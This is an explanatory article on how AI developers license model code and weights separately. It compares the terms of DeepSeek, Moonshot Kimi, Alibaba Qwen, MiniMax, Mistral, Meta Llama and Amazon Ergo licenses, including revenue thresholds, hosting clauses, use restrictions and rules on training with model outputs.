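# Split licensing of AI code and model weights as a way to control downstream use

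## What is licensed when a model is released?

Split licensing means releasing an AI model's code under one license and its trained weights under another, usually with stricter terms on the weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Developers publish them as files, which anyone with suitable hardware can download to run or modify the model. The code often has a permissive license, which allows almost any use, while the license on the weights may prohibit commercial use, large-scale hosting or particular purposes such as military work. Developers split licenses this way to give a model away while keeping some say over how people use it.

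### The parts of a release

A language model converts text into numbers and performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them to predict the next piece of text. The output can be written as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, f is the architecture (the fixed plan of which operations happen in which order) and θ is the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, divides a model in much the same way in its 2024 Open Source AI Definition, into the architecture, the parameters (including weights) and the inference code.

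Inference code loads the weights and computes f, so a recipient who has both the code and the weights can run the model. Training code, which produced θ, consists of the scripts that cleaned the data, the training program and its settings. With data and a great deal of hardware, a recipient can use it to repeat or vary the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips and 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Someone with only V3's code would have f but not θ, and would need computing and data on that scale to produce θ.

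Training data mostly helps people who want to check a model. Antipov (2026) points out in *Слово «open» стало любимым маркетингом ИИ* that they can use it to see where the text came from, which languages it covers and whether test questions leaked into the training. Developers who publish weights usually withhold the data.

For most recipients, the weights are the valuable part of a release. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists what people can do with them: run the model on their own machines for the price of hardware and electricity, pay a third party to host it, or fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on new data, which changes the weights and makes the model better at a task such as answering questions about Portuguese tax law. The result is a derivative model, as is a model made by merging several sets of weights or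 compressing one set to fit on a smaller computer.

That leaves the model's outputs, such as text, images or music. People can publish them, sell them or use them to train another model. Some weight licenses extend to this training.

### Why a license on the code is not enough

The weights θ can be used without the program their developer wrote. A weight file holds labeled tables of numbers, and a programmer who knows the architecture can write a different program for f, load the same file and get essentially the same answers.

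People normally ran V3 with software that DeepSeek had not written. DeepSeek labelled its own demonstration program "example only" and recommended SGLang, LMDeploy, TensorRT-LLM or vLLM, all made by other groups. Huawei's engineers adapted the model to their own framework and chips. Someone has to do this work for each new model. Transformers, a popular library from Hugging Face, did not directly support V3 when DeepSeek wrote its instructions. But when many people want a model, someone adds the support it needs.

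Suppose DeepSeek had banned commercial use in the code's license but put no such ban on the weights. A company that wanted to sell access to V3 would have avoided the ban by loading the weights into vLLM instead of using DeepSeek's code. A copyright license on one program does not cover a program that someone else wrote independently. Patents are a possible exception, because a patent on a method can cover every program that uses it. A developer who wants terms to follow the model therefore has to attach them to the weights.

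### What a license is

A license is permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid. Copyright law forbids people to copy, change or redistribute someone else's protected work, and a license allows these acts for those who follow its terms. Many licenses are also contracts, in which the recipient promises something in return. DeepSeek's (2023) license for its weights grants copyright and patent permissions, and it is also an agreement between "You and DeepSeek", governed by Chinese law, with disputes reserved for the courts of the company's home city.

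A license matters only if the licensor had a right to refuse permission, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. The Open Source Initiative wants code released under approved "licenses" but parameters under approved "terms" because, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody yet knows which legal mechanism will apply to parameters.

Licenses on code and weights fall into a few families. Permissive licenses, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use as long as the recipient keeps the notices. Non-commercial licenses, such as Creative Commons' CC BY-NC, let people copy and adapt the work but not make money with it. Use-restricted licenses, such as the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), allow commercial use but forbid a list of purposes. In *AI weights are not open "source"*, the investor Sijbrandij (2023) proposed calling these licenses "ethical"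 to stop people from calling them open. Licenses often mix these elements. For example, Meta's license for its Llama models combines use restrictions with a limit based on how many users a company has.

Restrictive weight licenses are common. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries adopted a set of non-binding labels, among them "Open Weights AI" for weights under an open source license and "Weights Available AI" for weights whose license limits commerce, geography or purpose. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models that month. Of the 40 that were not closed, half fell under each label. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report carry a license the Initiative has approved. In everyday speech, "open-weight" covers both G7 labels,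 because people use it for any model whose weights they can download.

"Open source" is a much stronger claim than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative reserves it for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose, and holds that weights alone give people only part of that freedom. Its definition also requires the complete code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A model can therefore fall short because its developer withheld something, because its terms restrict use, or both. When volunteers tested the definition, Llama 2 failed, while Pythia and OLMo, two research models released with their training materials, passed. None of O'Grady's 40 models qualified, including the 20 with open source licenses on their weights. The definition may change, since the Open Source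 Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) in November opened a series of meetings on its future.

Developers can also use one license for everything they release. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive license that covers whatever a developer publishes, whether weights, data, documentation or code. Nvidia has adopted it, and the Foundation submitted it to the Open Source Initiative for approval in August. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that there was no compelling reason to prefer it to Apache 2.0.

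### DeepSeek-V3 before and after March 2025

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, it put two license files in the repository, the MIT License for the code and the DeepSeek License Agreement for the model. The company had also applied the DeepSeek License Agreement to V2, as a participant noted in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *DeepSeek-R1*.

DeepSeek's agreement allowed commercial use, so rivals could sell V3, but it prohibited eleven uses. These included any military use, exploiting or harming minors, spreading verifiable falsehoods to hurt people, and making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who passed on the weights or offered the model as a hosted service had to bind their own users to the same restrictions.

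DeepSeek's agreement defines the "Model" as the learnt weights and parameters, and "Complementary Material" as the source code and scripts that define, run, load or evaluate them. The duty to pass on the list of forbidden uses applies to the Model and its derivatives but expressly excludes the Complementary Material. A defence contractor could therefore have used DeepSeek's scripts to run its own model, but the agreement barred it from loading V3's weights for the same job.

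The agreement does not license the training data. DeepSeek claimed no rights in what users generate, although a forbidden use of an output still breaks the terms. The agreement's definition of a derivative covers fine-tuned copies of V3 and also any model trained on V3's outputs to perform like V3, even if that model contains none of V3's weights.

On 24 March 2025 DeepSeek uploaded V3-0324, an improved version of its V3 model, with an empty README file and no announcement. The release came to 641 gigabytes, mostly weight files. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison, who was the first to report it according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025), noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324* that the license was now MIT. DeepSeek (2025) confirmed the next day that its models were "now released under the MIT License", like R1, its reasoning model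 from earlier that year. The model card applies the MIT License to both the repository and the weights.

The new version dropped the list of forbidden uses and the duty to impose it on others. SiliconANGLE reported that developers could use the new version in commercial projects, which the old version also allowed.

According to DeepSeek, V3-0324 has the same structure as V3, so a user could keep the same program, swap the weight files and be free of the restrictions. Within hours, Awni Hannun, a researcher at Apple, had the new model running on a $9,499 Mac desktop, using a compressed 352-gigabyte copy of the weights and mlx-lm, which is not DeepSeek's code. Under the December agreement, that copy would have been a derivative, and whoever published it would have had to pass on all eleven prohibitions, but under the MIT license they only had to keep the copyright and license notice.

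DeepSeek did not say in its announcement whether the change also applied to the original V3 weights from December. Anyone still using those weights would have had to guess, though upgrading would have been more sensible.

### Meta's audio models

DeepSeek at least labelled its files clearly. With some of Meta's audio models, people had to ask.

The card for Meta AI's *MusicGen*, a 2023 model that generates music from a text description, clearly lists an MIT license for the code and CC BY-NC 4.0 for the weights. But MusicGen is built on EnCodec, a Meta model that turns audio into tokens, and Meta offered EnCodec in two places with different licenses. AudioCraft, the collection that includes MusicGen, had a non-commercial license for weights, while EnCodec's own repository had an MIT license. In *License?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, muazhuda asked which of the two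 applied. The only person to reply asked whether the license wasn't just for the training code. In *Update license*, another discussion on the site, sanchit-gandhi changed a different model's stated license from CC BY-NC to MIT on the grounds that EnCodec's license had changed.

Demucs, which separates a song into its instruments, also began at Meta, but the license on its weights is less clear. In the 2026 thread *Is the license: mit on these weights intentional?*, the user omer3211 recounted that the model's author had written in 2022 and 2023 that the MIT license did not cover the weights, which were for research only, and had cited the terms of MusDB, a music dataset. In July 2026 the weights appeared on Hugging Face with an MIT tag. omer3211, who maintains a small paid tool that relies on Demucs, asked whether the author had changed the terms or the export software had filled in the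 tag by default. No answer appears in the thread.

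## Why do developers restrict weights more than code?

Weights cost far more to replace than code. Outsiders can rewrite the inference code, as they did for DeepSeek's V3, but to replace the weights they would have to repeat the training and probably much of the research behind it.

Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and its accounts give an idea of how research costs compare with earnings from selling model access. 李 (2026) reported in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* that Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, about 2.2 times its revenue. It took in 825 million yuan from selling access to its models through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to Zhipu's servers. The gross margin on those sales was 24.6 percent, leaving about 203 million yuan, roughly a tenth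 of the research and development spending. A rival running the same weights also has to pay for servers, but not for the research.

The cost of training explains why a developer who wants to restrict something picks the weights. It doesn't force anyone to restrict them, and Zhipu itself gives weights away under the MIT License.

### Income from hosting

Few people can run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, so most users rent access from a company that hosts it. TMTPost's *免费的代价* explains that once developers release the weights, the income goes to whoever owns the servers. By mid-2026, Chinese models handled more than 60 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, but their developers' income did not match that share. When Willison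 wrote about the K3 weights in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), seven companies were already selling access to K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

Moonshot aimed K3's main restriction at these hosts. A company that runs models on its own servers and sells access (Model-as-a-Service) must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes a threshold. The license for K2, a year earlier, required only that very large users display the model's name. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the new threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

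Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) infers that Moonshot wants a share of the money when a large platform builds a business on its model. The exemptions support this, since a bank with billions in revenue can use K3 internally without asking. That would make little sense if Moonshot were worried about misuse or objected to commercial use in general.

Huxiu compares the new licenses to those of MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, which have changed their terms since 2018 because cloud companies hosted their open source products without paying. MongoDB makes a database, Elastic a search engine and HashiCorp tools for managing servers. All three restricted their code because it is the expensive part of their products, and customers bring their own data. AI developers also object to cloud companies hosting their models without paying, but they need to protect the weights rather than the code.

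Hosts have different options with weights than with code, though. After Elastic changed its license in 2021, Amazon took the last open version and continued developing it as OpenSearch. A host who dislikes K3's terms can keep offering K2, but making K2 as good as K3 would take a lot of further training as well as a team of programmers. Switching to another developer's model would be easier. Huxiu points out that developers and hosts can do this when a model of similar quality is available under the MIT License.

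### Protecting the developer's own products

In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, its largest model so far, under a license of its own. Like Moonshot's license, it requires large hosts to negotiate. It also covers a second kind of business, the "AI Work Assistant", which mostly means software for coding and office work. According to Huxiu, the license names Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Translation tools and shopping apps fall outside the definition.

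Qoder is a coding platform. QwenWork is an office platform that Alibaba combined from three earlier products and launched alongside the model, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Releases New Qwen Model, Consolidates AI Office Tools* (2026). The Qwen team recommends both in its GitHub repository as ways to use Qwen3.8. Huxiu concludes that Alibaba is happy for people to build applications on Qwen, but not for a company to use its best weights for free to compete with Qoder. Forkast likewise reads the license as an attempt to tax or control competitors who build on the model.

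The license apparently exists to protect Alibaba's AI products rather than its other businesses. Huxiu quotes nobody at Alibaba on the motive, so this is an inference, but the license's terms support it well. If Alibaba had only wanted a share of hosting income, the clause on hosts would have been enough. The license also exempts shopping apps, which is a little surprising because Alibaba is one of the world's largest online retailers.

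Alibaba left a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3.8-27B, under Apache 2.0. The company says this model can run on a laptop once compressed, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Huxiu describes the small models as a funnel that draws developers towards Qwen. Alibaba probably also has less revenue to lose on small models, since people who can run a model at home have less need to pay a host.

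Alibaba has switched between restrictive and permissive licenses. In 2023 it required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for permission to use the first Qwen model, then moved many of its models to Apache 2.0 to attract developers. Later in August 2026 it tightened the terms again for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental model, requiring hosts and makers of work assistants to get permission for commercial use whatever their revenue. The license text in the Hugging Face discussion *Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?* covers the inference code as well as the weights, so this release is not split.

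### Conditions inherited from training data

Some developers restrict weights because their training data came with license restrictions. Asteroid, a toolkit for separating sounds in a recording, is one example. According to its *Pretrained models*, the developers share all their trained models under CC BY-SA 3.0, the license of the original training data. That license requires people who adapt a work to keep the same terms, and the developers' policy in effect treats a trained model as an adaptation of the recordings.

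The best documented case is Demucs, Meta's music separation model. Its author, Alexandre Défossez, attributed the research-only limit on the weights to MusDB, a collection of 150 songs with separate recordings of the vocals, drums, bass and remaining accompaniment. The terms of *MUSDB18* (2017) allow only educational use and prohibit commercial use without the copyright holders' express permission. Its compilers could not have chosen looser terms on their own because they had not made the music. SigSep, which maintains the collection's website, lists 46 tracks from another dataset under a non-commercial Creative Commons license. Users must request access to the songs, and the maintainers check the requests by hand.

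In three GitHub discussions that omer3211 found, Défossez told users that the weights were "provided for research purpose", making it clear that they were not meant for commercial products.

The MIT tag on the upload of 11 July 2026 made it unclear again whether the Demucs weights could be used commercially. omer3211 asked Défossez whether the tag was deliberate and described a paid tool in which customers upload their own audio, Demucs separates the instruments, and the tool shows measurements of each one. The tool never passes on the weights or publishes the separated tracks. omer3211 offered to switch to another model if Défossez did not want commercial use, and added, "I'd just rather know than assume."

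Nobody replied in the thread. Ecosyste.ms' *demucs* (2026) records that a new version of the Demucs software came out on the same day, also under MIT. That is consistent with Défossez deciding to put everything under one license, but also with the software's license ending up on the weights by accident.

Others have had to decide for themselves which license covers the weights, and they disagree. starkdmi converted the newly uploaded weights to another format for *Demucs MLX* and stated that MIT covers both the code and the official weights. The page for another conversion, *HTDemucs (LibTorch / CoreML Ready)*, lists MIT for the code but CC BY-NC 4.0 for the weights, because of "research constraints derived from training data". A company choosing between the two copies would find conflicting advice about whether it may use Demucs in a product.

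Even a clear answer from Défossez might not settle the matter. If the terms on the songs extend to a model trained on them, only the songs' owners can waive those terms. Otherwise, Meta and Défossez could have released the model under MIT from the start. Demucs differs in this way from K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, where a company can at least negotiate with the developer for permission to do something the license forbids.

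### Misuse and lawsuits

Developers also say they restrict weights to prevent misuse, as Meta did in 2023 when it limited its first Llama model to research. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests and close accounts, but it can't use these controls on someone who has downloaded the weights.

MiniMax, a Chinese company, has explained its worries about this in unusual detail. In the summer of 2026 it released the weights of H3, a video-generation model, under a license that excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. People there need a separate license to use the weights, but they can use H3 freely through MiniMax's API.

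MiniMax explained its exclusions in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Any License Question Ask here!*. It said the American exclusion "stems from our ongoing generative video copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios". It attributed the other three to regulation of AI-generated video that is still changing. MiniMax said it can guard against misuse involving minors, copyright violations and unsafe content on its own servers, but cannot ensure the same once others run and modify the model. It had considered waiting until the law was clear everywhere, but decided to release the weights with limits that it said were not meant to be permanent.

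MiniMax gives both misuse and legal risk as reasons, but its list of excluded territories points to legal risk. Someone in Brazil or India can make an abusive video with H3 as easily as someone in France. The excluded territories differ from the rest, by MiniMax's own account, because of a lawsuit in one and unsettled rules in the others.

The application process suggests the same thing. MiniMax wrote that it would review how applicants planned to use the model and confirm that safeguards were in place. But when a user complained about the exclusions, Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, replied that anyone who applied would "auto get access". If that is right, the form cannot screen out people with bad intentions, though it would still give MiniMax a record of each applicant's promise to follow local law, which might be useful in a dispute. Another user said that people in the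 excluded countries could still download the model, and that only companies would comply.

### Why DeepSeek and Zhipu chose MIT

DeepSeek and Zhipu face the same training costs and the same hosts, yet both release their flagship weights under the MIT license. On 13 August 2026, DeepSeek published new weights for V4-Pro under that license, which lets anyone use them for free, and announced higher prices for running the model through its API. The peak-hour price of a million output tokens went from 6 yuan to 27.

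According to leaked minutes quoted by Huxiu, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company sets its prices to earn back its outlay in ten months and that third-party hosts cannot match its costs. Liang argued that even with a fully open model, few companies have the will and the staff to run it that efficiently. If he is right, DeepSeek does not need a license to keep hosts from undercutting it.

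The August price rise weakens this argument, as Huxiu notes. The further DeepSeek's prices rise above its costs, the easier it is for other hosts to undercut it. Suppose a host spends 15 yuan to produce a million tokens. It would have lost money matching DeepSeek's old price, but now it can charge 20 yuan at peak hours, undercut DeepSeek and still make a profit.

Zhipu moved to the MIT license in stages. It limited the first version of ChatGLM-6B to non-commercial research, then let companies use the next two generations commercially if they registered, and has used MIT for its open flagship models since GLM-4.5 in July 2025. TMTPost attributes the difference from Moonshot to how the two companies earn money. Zhipu sells access to its own models, so the more places GLM runs, the more developers get used to it and become paying customers. Moonshot depends on other companies' hosting, so it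 has to secure its share through the license.

The figures do not fit this explanation very well. TMTPost itself puts the API's share of Moonshot's income at more than 70 percent, so Moonshot also sells a lot of access. Zhipu had little API income to protect when it adopted the MIT license. Its API brought in only 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025, and almost three quarters of its revenue for the whole year came from installing models on customers' own machines. Zhipu must have been betting on future API income.

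The strategy seems to have worked. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports that the API replaced installations as Zhipu's main source of revenue, bringing in 86.5 percent of the total in the first half of 2026. 李 notes that the average price of API access roughly doubled over the same year, so Zhipu was not just attracting customers with low prices. It is hard to tell how much the MIT License contributed, because Zhipu's models also improved. The license may even have reduced installation revenue, which fell by more than half, because customers with their own servers have less reason to pay for a model they can download for free.

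吕 (2026), in *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*, reported from Zhipu's earnings call that its chairman, Liu Debing, expects rivals to catch up quickly with a lead on any single benchmark. Liu thinks the price of a given level of intelligence will keep falling, and that a developer can charge more only for a model that completes tasks others cannot. On this view, a restrictive license protects a model that soon loses much of its value.

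In August Zhipu gave away computing as well as weights. It ran an unnamed model for free on OpenRouter, serving more than 500,000 users in six days, then revealed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash and released its weights under the MIT license. Zhipu can afford this because investors are funding it. The company lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and raised about 31.4 billion Hong Kong dollars in July by selling new shares.

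## What do restrictive weight licenses require?

A restrictive weight license can be short. The license for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* has only five numbered clauses and borrows much of its wording from the MIT License. It covers the inference and training code as well as the weights, so K3 is not strictly a split release. MiniMax did split an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, releasing the code under the MIT License and the weights under its own license, according to IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a comparison of eight developers' terms. Whether the code has a separate license makes little difference to most users, since they run the weights with other people's programs.

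### Non-commercial clauses

MiniMax released the language model M2.7 in April 2026 for non-commercial use only. Any commercial use requires "a separate, prior written authorization". MiniMax (2026) defines commercial use as use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". CC BY-NC 4.0, the license on MusicGen's weights, differs only in adding the words "or directed towards" to this definition. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the use rather than the kind of user, so a company can make non-commercial use of a model and a charity can make commercial use.

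MiniMax gives examples of commercial and non-commercial use. Selling a product that relies on the model is commercial, and so is deploying a fine-tuned copy for a commercial purpose. Personal use is free, "including self-hosted deployment for coding", as is non-commercial research or teaching by non-profits and universities. These examples overlap when a freelance programmer runs M2.7 at home and bills a client for the code, which is both self-hosted coding and selling a service that relies on the model. They also don't clearly cover a non-profit hospital that drafts discharge letters with M2.7, since it is not doing research or teaching and isn't obviously seeking commercial advantage.

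Nvidia's 2023 license for Prismer, a model that answers questions about images, allows only non-commercial use, which it defines as "research or evaluation purposes only". The lawyer Mitchell, in *NVIDIA Prismer License*, finds this definition surprisingly narrow because it leaves out education, private entertainment and charity. A university lecturer could use M2.7 in class but not Prismer. Mitchell adds that many non-commercial licenses don't define "non-commercial".

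Mistral, a French developer, releases some of its models under one of two restrictive licenses. Its Non-Production License forbids anyone to supply the model "in the course of a commercial activity". Its Research License is stricter and forbids a company's employees to use the model in the course of business. An engineer could therefore test Prismer at work, but not a model under Mistral's Research License.

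### Threshold clauses

Counting users or revenue is easier than judging a purpose, and MiniMax switched to a revenue limit with M3, released two months after M2.7. Companies can use M3 commercially without asking permission until a product's revenue passes the limit. Huxiu reports that some users thanked MiniMax for listening, although others still found the definition of commercial use vague.

Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.5 sets a threshold for a single product, while Mistral's license for its coding model Devstral 2 sets one for the whole company. *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (Willison, 2026) quotes both clauses. Mistral's flagship of October 2026, Large 4, has no threshold, and every company that sells access to hosted models needs Mistral's permission to use it commercially, according to *Mistral Large 4* (KIberblick, 2026). These terms are much more restrictive than those of its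 predecessor, Large 3, which Mistral released under Apache 2.0 (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). Amazon released its coding model Ergo on 1 December 2026 with a threshold for hosts much like K3's (KIberblick, *Amazon Ergo*, 2026).

In the table, "group revenue" means the revenue of a company together with its affiliates.

| Model | Applies to | What counts | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
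| Llama 4 | Everyone | Users of all the group's products in the month before Llama 4's release | 700 million | Must request a license from Meta |
| Kimi K2.5 | Commercial products | The product's monthly users or monthly revenue | 100 million users or $20 million | Must display "Kimi K2.5" |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts | Group revenue over any 12 consecutive months | $20 million | Needs an agreement before any commercial use |
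| Kimi K3 | Commercial products | The product's monthly users or monthly revenue | 100 million users or $20 million | Must display "Kimi K3" |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosts and makers of AI work assistants | Yearly group revenue | $50 million | Needs a separate agreement |
| MiniMax M3 | Commercial products | The product's yearly revenue | $20 million | Needs authorization (below the limit, a label and a one-time notice) |
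| Devstral 2 | Everyone | The company's worldwide revenue in the preceding month | $20 million | No rights under the license |
| Mistral Large 4 | Hosts | Nothing | None | All hosts need a license for commercial use |
| Amazon Ergo | Hosts | Group revenue over 12 months | $20 million | Needs a separate contract |

Five of these licenses use the figure of $20 million, but not always in the same way. The limit for K2.5 is $20 million a month from a product, or $240 million a year. A hosting group with $30 million in yearly revenue is over the limit for K3 and Ergo, but its $2.5 million a month is far below the limits for K2.5 and Devstral 2.

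Meta counts users only once, for the month before Llama 4 came out in April 2025, so a company that had 600 million users then and has 900 million now can still use Llama 4 without asking Meta for permission. Alibaba's license for an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, applies its limit of 100 million users continuously, so a growing company can cross it at any time.

K3's clause counts revenue over "any consecutive 12 months", so read literally, it still requires an agreement from a host that passed $20 million in 2024 and has shrunk since. The host must sign before using K3 commercially, with no grace period, and the license does not address a service that is already running when revenue passes $20 million. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a host with $2 million in sales can pass the threshold as soon as a larger company buys it.

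Devstral 2's clause is the harshest. Users above its revenue limit are "not authorized to exercise any rights under this license", and the revenue of a user's employer counts too. An employee of a large bank apparently has no license to try Devstral 2, even at home in their own time.

### "Model as a Service"

Whom the clauses on hosts cover depends on how each license defines hosting. Moonshot defines Model as a Service as giving others access to a model that allows them "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes products that embed the model "within specific features or harnesses" (a harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools, for example to edit files). It also excludes companies that only relay requests to models hosted by others. The license for Mistral Large 4 has a very similar definition.

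Neither license defines how much control is meaningful. A company that sells raw API access is clearly a host, and a shop whose help page answers questions about deliveries clearly is not. Products such as a general chat app fall in between. Customers can type whatever they like, which gives them a great deal of control over the inputs, and that alone is enough to meet the definition. The app's maker would have to argue that a chat box is a specific feature. KIberblick advises anyone building such a product on Large 4 to ask Mistral first.

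A company can also count as a host under K3's license without hosting K3. The license's threshold applies if the user or an affiliate "operates a Model as a Service business" with any model, and the company then needs Moonshot's agreement to use K3 for "any commercial purpose". For example, a cloud company that sells access to DeepSeek's models would need the agreement even if it wanted K3 only for a travel app. The license exempts use of K3 through Moonshot's own products or a certified partner.

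### Four companies

Four examples illustrate how these terms affect companies. The first is a hosting startup with $19 million in yearly revenue, all from selling access to models. The second is a cloud company that also sells model access, with $10 billion in revenue and fewer than 700 million users when Llama 4 came out. The third makes a coding assistant, earns $60 million a year from it and offers no API. The fourth is a large bank whose staff use the model internally.

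| Model | Hosting startup | Cloud company | Coding assistant | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Allowed with label | Allowed with label | Allowed with label | Allowed |
| Kimi K2.5 | Allowed | Allowed, with label if the service is large enough | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kimi K3 | Allowed | Needs agreement | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Allowed | Needs agreement | Needs agreement | Allowed |
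| MiniMax M3 | Allowed with label and notice | Depends on the service's revenue | Needs authorization | Unclear |
| Devstral 2 | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Mistral Large 4 | Needs license | Needs license | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Amazon Ergo | Allowed | Needs contract | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The startup can use everything except Large 4 without negotiating. If it earns another $1.5 million a year, it will need agreements for K3 and Ergo. It will then also need one for M3 if all its revenue comes from a service that uses M3.

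The cloud company needs an agreement for K3 even if it earns nothing from the model yet. Huxiu compares a similar pair of companies to show that Moonshot's clause depends on a host's total size, not on how much it makes from Kimi. M3's threshold instead depends on the revenue of the "product or service" that uses the model. If the cloud company starts a separate M3 service with $5 million in annual sales, it only has to add the label and notify MiniMax. But if "product or service" means its whole model platform, it may be over the limit from the first day. The same question arises with K2.5's label requirement.

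Whether the company needs permission for its coding assistant depends on how each model's developer classifies the product. Alibaba's license names coding tools, so at $60 million the company needs permission to use Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot's license doesn't name them, and a coding assistant fits its exception for harnesses fairly well. If the company later lets customers call the model directly from their own programs, it becomes a host and needs agreements for K3, Large 4 and Ergo. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, advises companies to consider how a product's use may change before they choose a model.

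The bank can comply most easily, except with Devstral 2's license. But K3's definition of internal use excludes any use that makes the model's "outputs" available to third parties, such as drafting letters to mortgage customers or writing code for the bank's mobile app. The bank still doesn't need an agreement, because it isn't a host, but it might have to display "Kimi K3" in the app if K3 counts as "used for" a service that earns more than $20 million a month. Moonshot probably didn't intend to cover cases like this, but the wording allows that reading.

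None of the four could safely use M2.7 without MiniMax's authorization. The bank has the best argument for not needing it, since it sells nothing that contains the model, but saving staff time is easy to describe as a commercial advantage.

### Labels and names

These licenses differ in who must display a label and where. Moonshot asks for the Kimi name only on very large products. MiniMax does the reverse, asking small companies to label products built on M3. Anyone who distributes a product with Llama 4 must display "Built with Llama", whatever their size. The licenses for Large 4 and Ergo don't require anyone to display a name.

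Meta and MiniMax accept a label on a website, in a blog post or in the documentation, but Kimi's name must appear prominently "on the user interface". This requirement is hard to apply to a company that sells K3 only through an API, because its customers' programs send requests without anyone viewing a screen. The company could put the name on the page where customers manage their accounts, but it is unclear from the license whether that is enough.

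Under Meta's license, anyone who uses Llama 4's outputs to train a model and then distributes that model must also "include 'Llama' at the beginning of any such AI model name". In the same situation, Alibaba's license for Qwen2.5-72B requires only a notice, such as "Improved using Qwen", in the product's documentation.

### Use restrictions

M2.7's license ends with a list of five prohibited uses, while DeepSeek's old list had eleven. Users agree not to "assist with, engage in or otherwise support any military purpose", which is so broad that it could cover payroll software for an air base. The ban on misinformation is much narrower because it applies only to someone who intends to cause harm. The list also forbids illegal content, the exploitation of minors, and discrimination or hate speech.

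Developers differ on whether their models may be used for decisions about people's lives. Tencent, the Chinese company behind the Hunyuan models, prohibits high-stakes automated decisions in areas such as credit, employment and medicine. Amazon allows Ergo to play a part in such decisions if the user arranges human oversight, tests the system and informs the people who use it. A bank could therefore consider Ergo for help with loan applications, though this would be riskier in the EU. Amazon states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and it leaves the risk to whoever builds them.

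Amazon's policy also forbids users from deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. One day after the release, KIberblick found versions of Ergo on Hugging Face with the safeguards disabled, and it warns that anyone who uses them breaks the license.

K3's license does not list forbidden purposes. It only requires users to comply with "applicable laws and regulations", which they would have to do anyway. A weapons manufacturer could therefore use K3 in its work wherever the law allows, as long as it is not a host. A cloud company would have to sign an agreement before hosting even a homework helper built on K3.

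### Passing the terms on

Some licenses include a pass-through clause, which obliges anyone who shares the model to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Without one, people could easily avoid the restrictions by getting a copy from someone else. DeepSeek's old agreement had such a clause for its forbidden uses. Nvidia's license for Prismer similarly lets people who build on it choose their own terms as long as they keep the non-commercial limit.

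Mistral's license for Devstral 2 instead applies its revenue limit to the model and anything based on it, "whether provided by Mistral AI or by a third party". The limit therefore still binds a large company that downloads a fine-tuned copy from a hobbyist who never mentioned it. K3's license is less explicit, but its two thresholds cover derivative works, and every copy must include the license text.

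Copyleft clauses, like the one on Asteroid's audio models, go furthest, because the whole license carries over to any modified version that people share. Cooley notes that companies occasionally find these clauses in model licenses, and that the clauses can conflict with keeping a product's source code secret.

Hosts can also add restrictions that the developer's license lacks. Databricks, an American company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their outputs to build a competing AI system. K3's license puts no such limit on people who download the weights, so two companies could use the same model under different rules, depending on where they got it.

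### Training on outputs and the meaning of "derivative"

Suppose a company has a large model write a million worked answers to programming questions, then trains a small model of its own on them. The small model contains none of the large one's weights, but it has learned from it. Whether the company may do this depends heavily on the license:

- Tencent prohibits it for Hunyuan, whose outputs nobody may use "to improve any other AI model".
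- Meta had a similar ban in its Llama 2 license, but under Llama 4's the company may go ahead if it puts "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.
- DeepSeek's old agreement allowed it, but counted a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's as a derivative.
- Mistral's Non-Production License states that outputs are not derivatives.
- Amazon included no rule on the matter in Ergo's license.

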